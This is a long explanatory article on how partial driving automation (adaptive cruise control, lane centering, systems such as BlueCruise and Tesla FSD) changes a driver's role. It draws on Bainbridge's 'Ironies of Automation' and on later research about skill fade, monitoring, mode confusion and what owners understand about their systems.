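# The ironies of automation in driving: how partial automation changes the skill drivers need and the skill they keep

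## What does partial automation do, and what does it leave to the driver?

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. It combines two features that carmakers also sell separately. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Brand names for the combination include Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise.

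With both features on, the driver stops operating the car and starts supervising a machine that operates it. Psychologists worried about this kind of work long before it existed in cars. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a task leaves people with its hardest parts and takes away the practice that prepared them for those parts. Whether her argument holds for driving depends first on what the car takes over.

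### The levels of automation

The standard definitions come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International, which sets out six levels. *Advanced driver assistance*, written by Mueller for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains them in plain words. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 a system helps with one part of driving for extended periods, as ACC or lane centering does on its own. Level 2, partial automation, combines the two. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving while it is on. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, can drive without that person within set areas or conditions. A Level 5 system would work everywhere, but none exists.

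The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is by far the largest for the driver, though the numbering makes it look like any other. SAE splits driving into three jobs: moving the car, detecting and responding to objects and events, and acting as the fallback when something goes wrong. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from a data-sharing partnership of nine carmakers and the US road safety regulator, sets out who does each job. At Level 2 the system moves the car, but the driver still does the other two jobs, as at Level 0.

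SAE's 2018 edition lists the driver's duties, which Canellas and Haga (2020) quote in full in *Unsafe At Any Level*. The system steers and controls speed, and switches off at once when the driver tells it to. The driver does the rest of the driving, supervises the system, intervenes when safety requires it, and takes over the whole driving task immediately "whenever required or desired". The driver also decides whether and when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off.

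An SAE level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can move between Level 0 and Level 2 many times in a trip. The level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE's example, someone who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting the role.

### How adaptive cruise control works

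The driver picks a speed and a following gap, usually from a few settings. Radar, a camera or both then measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. On a clear road, the system holds the chosen speed. When a slower vehicle comes into range, the system brakes or reduces power until the car is at the chosen gap, then matches the other vehicle's speed. It accelerates back to the chosen speed once the lane clears. Some versions can follow a car to a stop and start moving again.

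Engineers commonly define the gap in seconds, with a few metres added so that the cars do not touch at a standstill:

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

With a standstill distance of 5 m, a time gap of 1.5 s and a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph), the desired gap is 5 + 1.5 × 30 = 50 m. At half the speed, it is 27.5 m. The time gap stays constant because the following car needs time to respond, and it travels farther in that time at higher speeds.

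A simple controller then turns the gap into a command for the engine and brakes:

acceleration = a × (actual gap − desired gap) + b × (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)

Suppose another car cuts in 35 m ahead, also travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is 15 m too short, and with an illustrative value of 0.05 for *a*, the command is −0.75 m/s², a gentle slowing. If the other car is going 2 m/s faster, a value of 0.4 for *b* adds 0.8 m/s² and the two terms nearly cancel. The following car barely reacts, which is appropriate because the gap will widen without braking.

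Manufacturers tune ACC for comfort, which limits what it can handle. Suppose a system brakes at no more than 3 m/s² and the car approaches a stationary queue at 30 m/s. The system needs 150 m to stop, while a driver braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 56 m. If the system has not begun to slow with 150 m left, the driver has roughly three seconds to notice, conclude that it won't brake, and get a foot onto the brake. Those three seconds include any time the driver spends waiting to see whether the car will cope.

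### How lane centering works

A forward camera picks out the lane markings, and software fits curves to them. From these it estimates the car's lateral offset, meaning its distance to one side of the lane's center, and its heading error, the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction of the lane. It also estimates how sharply the road ahead bends. In its simplest form the steering rule is:

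steering angle = angle needed for the bend − p × lateral offset − q × heading error

With offset, heading and steering all counted as positive to the right, a car that sits or points too far right gets a correction to the left. Both terms are necessary because a car that steered on offset alone would reach the center still pointing across the lane, overshoot, and weave from side to side. The heading term straightens the car as it approaches the center. The software repeats the calculation many times a second, and an electric motor on the steering system applies the result.

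A car 1.8 m wide, centered in a lane 3.6 m wide, has only 0.9 m to spare on each side. If it is 0.3 m right of center and points one degree too far right at 30 m/s, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the line in a little over a second. Drivers steering manually make small corrections all the time, mostly without noticing, but they make hardly any when lane centering is on.

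Lane centering depends on an estimate of where the lane is. Mueller notes that worn markings and snow cause trouble for sensors that detect lane lines, and low light and bad weather can degrade sensors generally. Lane centering may also work only at certain speeds. In the 2018 and 2019 Nissan Rogue, it worked from 37 mph upward, or at lower speeds if there was a vehicle ahead to follow, while ACC worked up to 90 mph (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). The driver could therefore have speed control without steering, and had to know which of the two was running.

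### Emergency systems are a different thing

Most new cars also have two features that use much the same sensors as partial automation and control the same brakes and steering, but only for a moment. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Lane departure prevention briefly steers or brakes to correct the car's course when it is about to leave its lane.

Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is a useful quantity for AEB. When two cars are 50 m apart at the same speed, the gap is not closing, so AEB does nothing, though ACC may be making small adjustments. If the gap falls to 20 m and is closing at 15 m/s, impact is 1.3 seconds away. AEB typically warns the driver and primes the brakes, then brakes by itself if the driver does not respond. This does not always prevent the crash, but it can reduce the damage. In a 2013 demonstration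 that Mueller describes, IIHS ran a Mercedes into a parked Chevrolet at 25 mph and again at 12 mph, the speed to which the Mercedes's AEB had slowed it from 25 mph in track tests. The damage came to about $28,000 at 25 mph and $5,700 at 12 mph.

Lane departure prevention does nothing while the car wanders within its lane. It intervenes when the car reaches the line with the turn signal off, and then the driver steers again. Many carmakers call this feature "lane keeping assist", which is confusing because it sounds like lane centering.

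SAE excludes both emergency features from its definition of driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A car with only these features is at Level 0. The table also shows the share of new American cars that had each system, based on PARTS's count of model year 2023 vehicles built by the end of July 2023.

| System | When it acts | What it does | SAE level | Share of new US cars |
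|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Continuously, once on | Holds speed or gap | 1 | 68.2% |
| Lane centering | Continuously, once on | Steers to the middle of the lane | 1 | 53.9% |
| Both combined | Continuously, once on | Steers and controls speed | 2 | 33.8% |
| Automatic emergency braking | When a collision is imminent | Brakes | 0 | 94.0% |
| Lane departure prevention | When the car is about to leave its lane | Corrects briefly | 0 | 86.3% |

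Drivers whose cars have only automatic emergency braking (AEB) still steer, brake and judge gaps themselves, while those who use adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering on every highway trip leave most of that to the car. Worries about wandering attention and lost practice therefore concern mainly the continuous systems. The distinction also matters for crash statistics, because a car with partial automation nearly always has AEB too, and crashes prevented by one can easily be credited to the other.

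### What the driver still has to do

The driver's largest remaining job is to watch the road. A Level 2 system responds to only some of what is there, usually the vehicle ahead and the lane lines. The driver must notice everything else, as well as any vehicle ahead or lane line that the sensors miss. SAE (2022) tells users that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

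The driver also has to recognise that a system that works on a motorway may fail at roadworks, and switch it off before reaching them. The car may do little to help with this. The Nissan and BMW systems that Cicchino studied did not use maps to restrict use to suitable roads, so above the minimum speed drivers chose where to use them.

The last step is the takeover, when the driver returns to manual control. A Level 3 car has to prompt the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may do so, but the driver cannot count on it. In *levels of automation*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' own trade association, expects the driver to be ready "with or without warning".

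Canellas and Haga, who have studied automation in aviation and the military, think this division of labour is badly conceived. Following Bainbridge, they call it leftover allocation: engineers automate whatever the technology permits and assume, without checking, that a human can do the rest. They object most to leaving the driver to decide when the system should be off, which requires knowledge of its inner workings that drivers do not have. They open with the case of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention.

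In SAE's defence, its document is a classification and states that it imposes no requirements. It doesn't prevent carmakers from building Level 2 cars that support their drivers well. But the criticism is right that the levels show who is supposed to do each job without showing whether people manage to do it.

### What is on sale in late 2026

The systems on the market differ mainly in whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and in where the systems work. The simplest are hands-on highway systems, which keep the car centered in its lane and maintain a gap to the car ahead while the driver holds the wheel. The Nissan and BMW systems above were of this type.

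Hands-free highway systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The first version of BlueCruise, in 2021, kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead on a limited set of highways. Ford added hands-free lane changes in 2022, and the 2027 F-150 pickup can use the system while towing. Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, and Ford put more than half a million equipped vehicles on the road in 2025. These systems are still Level 2, so the driver must watch the road.

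Point-to-point systems automate the most driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, follows a navigation route on city streets and highways, making turns and responding to traffic lights. Despite its name, it is also a Level 2 system. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after German objections that the old name misled buyers. The American name has not changed. Tesla has promised that customers' cars will get a version that needs no supervision in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

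Privately owned cars that let the driver look away are still rare. Mercedes-Benz brought a Level 3 system to American buyers in the 2024 model year. GM's version could arrive in 2028 at the earliest, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026).

Estimates of how common partial automation is depend on what is counted. According to Cicchino, more than half of new vehicle series in the United States offered it in 2023, but often as an option, which is why PARTS found it on only a third of cars built. PARTS covers about 80% of the American market and leaves out Tesla, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. The share is much lower among all registered vehicles, because many are older. The National Safety Council cites a forecast that 19% of registered American vehicles would have ACC with lane centering by 2027. Adoption has been faster in China. *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*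 (唐, 2026) quotes an industry ministry official who said in July that 70.5% of passenger cars so far that year, presumably new ones, had Level 2 systems and 34.2% had navigation-guided systems.

Drivers don't always use the automation their cars have, and the most detailed public numbers on use come from Tesla. The company counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year before. That total includes everyone who bought the software outright in earlier years and still has the car on the road, whether or not they ever switch it on (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). Tesla also reported FSD subscriptions on more than 75% of its new North American deliveries that quarter. Stumpf, in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, gives 55% for the quarter before. Neither number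 measures how many miles people drive with FSD. At the high end, some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

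## What are Bainbridge's ironies of automation?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what happens to the operators of process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, once an automatic controller runs the process and they stand by for the moments when it can't. She also took some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper doesn't discuss cars, but a driver supervising an automated system is in much the same position as those operators.

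Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect. She thought that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its operator may become, whereas engineers expected automation to make the human matter less. Some later accounts, such as *The ironies of human factors* (2025), present this as her first irony, but in her paper it introduces two others, both about the system's designers.

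### What designers leave behind

A designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate the operator. Ironically, the designer's own errors can become a major source of trouble in the running plant. Bainbridge gave no figures for this. She wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people may disagree about where an error began.

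Her other irony is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In a plant, normal running and shutdown might be automatic, while a person handles start-up and anything abnormal. The designer did not choose these tasks to suit people's abilities and may not have considered what help people need to do them. Partial automation similarly leaves drivers to handle roadworks and worn lane markings, and to decide when to switch the system off.

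Operators generally keep two jobs. They monitor the automatic system, and when it fails they take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge discussed taking over first.

### Why taking over gets harder

Bainbridge cites studies that compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with inexperienced operators it swung above and below the target. Practice refines timing and gain, meaning how large a correction to make for a given error. Bainbridge held that these refinements suffer most when people stop using a physical skill, so a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one.

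Operators whose skills have faded can no longer make the right movement in one go, so they make a movement, wait for the result and correct it. If the output starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the control. Correcting their own corrections also adds to their workload. They have probably taken over because something is already wrong, so they need to take unusual actions and be more skilled than average.

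Steering into a bend works in a similar way. A practised driver turns the wheel by about the right amount and then makes small adjustments, while someone out of practice might turn too little, see the car run wide, and then turn too much. Lane centering takes over most of those steering adjustments, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) does the same for the pedals. Drivers may get worse after months of this, but De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, found little experimental evidence of de-skilling from any kind of automation.

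Taking over also means working out what has gone wrong. Operators can devise a response to an unfamiliar fault only if they know how the process behaves. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, which Bainbridge illustrated by asking readers to think of a subject they had once passed an exam in and had not thought about since. This kind of knowledge also develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Classroom lessons cannot replace that practice, because students will not understand or remember much of them without practical exercises.

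Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and she reported some concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Most people who supervise partial automation today learned to drive without it. They know from experience that brake lights far ahead mean slowing down soon, and that a car edging towards the line may be about to change lanes. Someone who learns to drive with ACC and lane centering switched on may pick up less of this, and the gap would not show while the systems worked.

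Even an expert in full practice needs to know the current state of the process. For Bainbridge, this included not only the dial readings but also the predictions and decisions operators had already made about the process, including what they intended to do next. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately has very little information to act on.

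Drivers build a smaller mental picture of their situation than Bainbridge's process operators do, and they build it faster. Someone driving manually in the middle lane often knows that a van is coming up on one side and that there is room to swerve to the other. A supervising driver whose attention has drifted has to find this out while taking back control.

### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was beyond human ability. Citing vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without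 noticing what they are. Operators also check a system less when it has usually worked in the past, which researchers now call automation complacency.

"Impossible" was too strong a word, because how well people keep watch depends heavily on how conspicuous the signal is. Mackworth's observers watched a marker move round a circle in even steps and had to spot its rare double steps, which they could miss by blinking. In a 1963 experiment by Loeb and Binford, people listened for faint sounds over 100 minutes. They missed about 70% of the sounds 0.6 decibels louder than the background noise, but only about 1% of those 2.1 decibels louder.

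A driver who is looking at the road will easily see a lorry stopped across the lane, but may not notice that the automation has failed. When ACC has not detected the lorry, the car seems to be behaving normally until the moment it should have begun to brake, and the first sign of the failure is that it does not slow down.

A more serious irony, for Bainbridge, is that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator can, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer considers more variables, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can follow its workings in real time. Operators can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to control the process, it is hard to see on what grounds a human should overrule the computer.

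This part of the argument fits cars less well. ACC and lane centering are comfort features, and the driver can see through the windscreen whether the car is in its lane and the gap ahead is sensible. But drivers cannot see what the sensors have detected, so a system about to brake for a stationary car looks just like one that has not detected it. The irony applies more to point-to-point systems, because they also choose lanes and gaps in traffic, for reasons the driver cannot inspect.

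Bainbridge also wrote that a "very boring but very responsible" job is one of the worst types, unless operators are confident that they could take over. She knew of one automated plant where the night operators took over the controls unless managers were there. Bored drivers can go back to manual control whenever they like, or they can pick up a phone.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge recommended changes to automated systems rather than a return to manual control. She wanted alarms where someone must notice a rare event quickly, with further alarms to check the first ones if necessary, but she warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Similarly, lane centering that steered against a strengthening crosswind would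 hide the wind from the driver, who would feel its full force at once on taking over.

The right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops and whether the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator thinks. Failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are second nature.

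To keep skills alive, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and told them to provide simulators instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She noted the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then keeping them in the system to provide intelligence.

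Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely need to intervene. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. By the same reasoning, drivers stay in practice if their lane centering disengages every few miles, but not if it disengages once a year.

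In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge asked how a computer could support a person who remains in control. It might offer advice, catch mistakes, improve the displays or take over some tasks at busy times. She cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better under manual control when they had a single thing to regulate, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggested that help is most useful when workload is high. Bainbridge added that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or human and machine will be like a team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what. She also wondered whether a perfectly clear display might be a mistake, because operators who take in information without having to think may learn less about the process.

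### How a car differs from a plant or a cockpit

| | Process plant | Airliner | Car with partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Minutes or seconds | Often minutes at cruising height, much less near the ground | Usually seconds |
| Training | From the employer | Selection, long training, regular tests | A driving test, and rarely any instruction in the automation |
| Help at hand | Colleagues and supervisors | A second pilot and air traffic control | Usually none |
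| Manual practice | Little when the process runs well | Some, but little on long flights | Some on most trips |
| Stopping | Often possible, at a cost | Impossible in the air | Possible within seconds, but risky in traffic |

The car's greatest disadvantage is how little time its driver has to respond. Airline pilots can take minutes to diagnose a problem, as Norman (2016) points out in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, and at cruising height they have five or six miles of air beneath them. A car at 60 mph covers about 90 feet every second. Norman estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand an anomaly, and in ten seconds the car travels about 900 feet. Many failures on the road happen so fast that, by Bainbridge's rule, they need an automatic response rather than a human one. Automatic emergency braking provides this for some of them.

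Most drivers also neither seek nor receive formal instruction in partial driving automation systems and learn mainly by trial and error, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*. Casner and Hutchins (2019) argued for minimum training standards in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*. In a debate included in De Winter and colleagues' paper, Abbink argues that handing control back and forth works in aviation only because airlines select their pilots, train them extensively, have them fly in pairs and give them strict procedures.

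Drivers get more manual practice than plant operators do. Bainbridge asked plant managers to give operators a few minutes of hands-on control in each shift, but most drivers get at least that much from parking, junctions and side streets. If drivers' skill does fade, the loss should therefore be narrower than in a plant, and mainly affect the skills they use at highway speed. Drivers are weak at emergency manoeuvres with or without automation, since even manual drivers hardly ever practise them. As automation spreads to city streets, drivers get less manual practice, and owners who use it for nearly every trip get little.

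A car can also stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. But an automated system will not stop for an obstacle it has not detected, and a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard.

### How the argument reached cars

By the mid-1990s, carmakers were preparing to sell adaptive cruise control and were borrowing ideas from aircraft design. Stanton and Marsden's *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (1996) asked what drivers could learn from pilots' experience. They took the case for automation seriously and listed 27 common driving errors with a possible technical fix for each, such as navigation systems for drivers who get into the wrong lane. But they found little evidence that drivers are close to overload except in unusual circumstances. If that is right, a system that runs all the time mostly reduces drivers' workload when it is already manageable.

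They drew on aviation to predict four kinds of trouble: disappointing benefits, unreliable equipment, lost skills, and designs that lead people into error. For example, they expected drivers to use ACC on roads it was not designed for, and to suffer mode confusion, believing that a system was doing one thing when it was doing another. Their evidence on skill was weaker. They cited the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which Spanish investigators attributed partly to the KLM captain's lack of recent experience flying routes. He was a training officer, so the case shows that a lack of practice can matter, but not that automation caused it.

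Stanton and Marsden preferred co-operative automation, in which the car steers or brakes if the driver does not, and the driver can always override it. Stanton and Young, in *A Proposed Psychological Model of Driving Automation*, later explained that ACC was a bigger step than it looked because it takes over some decisions, such as when to brake, while ordinary cruise control just relieves the driver's foot. Bainbridge's points about knowledge and judgement therefore apply to ACC, as do her points about physical skill.

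The first experiments put drivers in simulators. *Automotive automation* (Young and Stanton, 1997), which calls Bainbridge's paper inspirational, describes two of them. Nilsson (1995) had drivers approach a stationary queue, and 80% of the resulting collisions happened with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on. Nilsson attributed this to drivers' expectations of ACC rather than to reduced alertness. Stanton, Young and McCaulder (1996) made ACC miss the braking of the car ahead, and a third of the participants ran into it.

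Young and Stanton then measured how much work the automation removed. Thirty drivers, 25 years old on average, followed a car at 70 mph for ten minutes in each of four conditions. When they had attention to spare, they compared pairs of rotated stick figures, so more correct answers meant the driving was less demanding. They averaged 106 correct answers when driving manually, 114 with ACC, 179 with automatic steering and 215 with both. ACC alone made no significant difference, possibly because steering is the main work of driving, or because ACC made bends harder. Some participants said they felt ACC forcing them along.

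Together, the experiments support what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring and sudden takeovers, but they were too short to test what she wrote about fading skill. Norman argued in 1990 that the problem was poor feedback from machines that could handle only normal conditions, rather than automation itself. He thought designers should either improve such machines or remove them.

### Whether the ironies have been resolved

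Baxter and colleagues found in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Strauch reached the same conclusion in a 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, by comparing Bainbridge's argument with accidents. He had worked for the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, and had helped investigate several of the accidents.

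Some accidents closely match the ironies Bainbridge described. On the cruise ship Crown Princess in 2006, two captains chose unsuitable settings for the automatic navigation system and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply, took manual control and set off a series of growing swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder, which masked the problem until the autopilot reached its limit. The plane fell to 9,500 feet before the crew regained control. When an oil pipeline broke in Michigan in 2010, control room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. The supervisors they called in did no better, and Bainbridge had warned about supervisors who are out of practice themselves.

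Strauch added other ironies, one of which is that automation can conceal a lack of skill as well as cause it. The captain of an airliner that crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had a record of trouble with instrument approaches and usually left them to the autopilot. But the pilot controlled the speed by hand on that aircraft, and in cloud and snow he let it fall until the plane stalled. Another irony is that knowing about an error does not prevent it. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews crashed because they believed an automatic system was managing their speed and did not check. The airline in the 2013 crash discouraged its pilots from flying manually, although Bainbridge had recommended the opposite thirty years earlier.

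Accidents picked because they fit a theory cannot show how common such failures are, or how many crashes automation prevented. Strauch pointed out that flying had become much safer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the most recent fatal jet crash there was in 2013. This improvement is consistent with the ironies, which describe how people fail when they have to take over a problem from automation. A system can keep that weakness while its total number of accidents falls.

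He doubted that anyone would resolve the ironies soon. No system is free of faults, so the public and regulators will keep demanding a human backup, and relying on that backup creates the difficulty. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) reviews forty years of research and finds the core arguments little changed. It recommends holding automation back until it can do the whole task, and meanwhile using its sensors to inform drivers instead of replacing them.

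Aviation became safer partly through better training, closer oversight and routine analysis of flight recordings. Road traffic has much less of all three. Strauch thought research on ordinary drivers was particularly urgent, because many assumptions about how they would cope with automation came from studies of trained professionals.

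## What must a supervising driver know that a manual driver need not?

A supervising driver has to know where the automation works, which parts of it are on, what mistakes it tends to make and when to step in. A manual driver needs to know none of this. The supervising driver must also still be able to drive, since taking over means doing ordinary driving at short notice. On this view, partial automation makes most trips easier but increases what a driver needs to know.

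In 2016, Norman, Steve Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego warned that automation might free drivers' hands but require more mental effort. They pointed out that driving rarely goes badly wrong. Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles in 2014, with roughly one death for every 100 million miles. Automation that handles nearly everything will seldom need the driver, and like Bainbridge, they doubted that people could stay alert with so little to do. Yet the law expects drivers to be ready when something fails. Norman calls this requirement "very misguided" and thinks the most dangerous stage comes when automation does most of the job.

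The death rate makes drivers seem more idle than they are, because most of the mistakes they correct would not have killed anyone. But the argument, like Bainbridge's, gets stronger as the systems improve.

In their 2019 paper on driver training, Casner and Hutchins added evidence from aviation. As airliner autopilots became more complex, researchers found that pilots needed to understand more about the automation than anyone had expected in order to predict what it would do next. The operations manual for a Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, a typical Boeing 757 manual had 1,500 in 1983, and the Airbus A320 manual now has about 2,700. Page counts are a crude measure, because the aircraft differ in other ways. Airlines ended up teaching pilots how the automation behaves, how their own attention drifts, and how the job changes when part of it is automated. Casner and Hutchins want drivers to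 learn the same things before they use a partially automated car, even a rented or borrowed one.

### Knowing where the system works

Drivers first need to know what their system is supposed to do, and they can't rely on its name to find out. Casner and Hutchins cite University of Utah researchers who found that features with similar names did different things. A "lane-keeping" system, for example, might only give a warning and not steer. A driver used to continuous steering could borrow a car with such a system, relax their grip and drift out of the lane.

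A supervising driver must also know the system's limits. Owner's manuals list many of them, such as a minimum height below which the car may not detect a pedestrian. Some limits are easy to apply, such as a minimum speed, which the driver can check on the speedometer. Drivers can also see worn lane markings, but they have to guess whether the markings are too worn for the system. They usually cannot see what the sensors have missed.

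Canellas and Haga compare Level 2 to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate got the instructions. You know that your teammate may become unable to continue, that you will then have to finish the work immediately, and that any failure will be entirely your fault. The comparison is a little unfair, because drivers know how to drive and can see the road. It fits best when the limit lies in the software, where the driver can't see it, and less well for systems that work only on certain roads, because the car then makes part of the judgement itself.

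### Tracking which mode the car is in

*Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mode awareness" for knowing which automated functions a car has and which are active. Drivers who lack it risk the mode confusion that Stanton and Marsden predicted in 1996. Manual drivers hardly face this problem, because the car turns when they turn the wheel.

A supervising driver must know whether each feature is off, engaged, or armed, which means available but not yet controlling anything. Two features with three states each have nine possible combinations, though a car may not allow all of them. Casner and Hutchins found manuals in which adaptive cruise control (ACC) switches on above one speed and drops out below a different one. A function can also disengage by itself, or pass control to another function that does only part of the same job, with little to alert the driver. The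 dashboard display is often the only evidence of what the system is doing, and drivers may not look at it or may not understand it.

Brands also differ in how they respond when the driver steers. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep lane centering on during small adjustments within the lane, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop it, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. If a driver nudges the wheel to give a lorry more room, lane centering may stop while ACC stays on. On a straight road, the car still holds its speed and gap and feels much as it did before, so the driver may not notice the change until the next bend.

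### Predicting errors and deciding when to step in

Drivers who know which situations the system can't handle can watch more closely when they see one coming. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 simulator study in which drivers who understood adaptive cruise control better reacted faster in several situations where it did not respond.

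Experience teaches this slowly. Guy Mangiamele, who runs a firm that tests new car technology, praised Tesla's system but said it will get something wrong eventually, maybe after 500 or 1,000 miles (he was speaking in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*). If serious errors came at random, once every 1,000 miles on average, then:

chance of seeing no error in *d* miles = e^(−*d*/1,000)

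About 61% of drivers would cover their first 500 miles without seeing an error, but only 5% would cover 3,000 miles without seeing one. If the system improved to one serious error every 100,000 miles, about 89% of people driving 12,000 miles a year would see none in their first year. Most of them could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system doesn't make serious errors.

Deciding when to step in is a separate skill. In principle, a driver should intervene whenever the expected harm from a failure is greater than the harm of intervening needlessly. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary tap on the brake, the driver should brake whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. Almost any doubt meets that test, but a driver who acts on every doubt is close to driving manually. A driver who waits will usually see the car handle the situation and become more willing to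 wait next time. Drivers are also more tempted to wait when intervening is a nuisance, for example when they have to switch lane centering back on afterwards.

Knowing the system's weak points helps mainly because attention is limited and drivers have to decide where to direct it. A driver who watched the road as though the system were off, and overrode it at the first sign of trouble, could avoid most of this learning. That driver would need to know little about sensors and would soon notice if lane centering had dropped out. Carmakers ask for roughly this, and it is good advice, but it depends on sustained attention that Norman and his co-authors think people cannot give.

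### What owners understand about their systems

Many owners do not know which systems their car has. In the summer of 2025, Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later that came with ACC and lane keeping assist as standard. Of these, 17.1% said their car had no ACC and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assist. Those who answered correctly and confidently tended to mention that they had used the feature, that the car gave clear feedback, or that the dealer had explained it.

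The researchers checked the answers against a published list of standard equipment rather than inspecting the cars. Since every car on the list had both features, the survey could identify only owners who overlooked a feature. Owners who think their car has a feature it lacks are probably in more danger, because they may wait for the car to help when it can't.

Mason and colleagues surveyed 3,466 people for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, to test what drivers knew about how ACC and lane centering work. They found "moderate but incomplete" understanding among buyers. New-car buyers rated their own understanding higher than used-car buyers did, but did no better when tested. Fewer than one in six buyers in either group said the seller had told them what the systems needed to work, or when they might not work as expected.

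Owning a system seems to teach people little about it. In a 2021 study that Mason and colleagues cite, owners of cars with ACC scored 52% on knowledge of ACC, against 47% for people without it, and the two groups knew similarly little about its limits. Driving with ACC mostly shows people what it does when it works. Both 2026 papers recruited their respondents through online platforms, so the exact percentages may not hold for all drivers.

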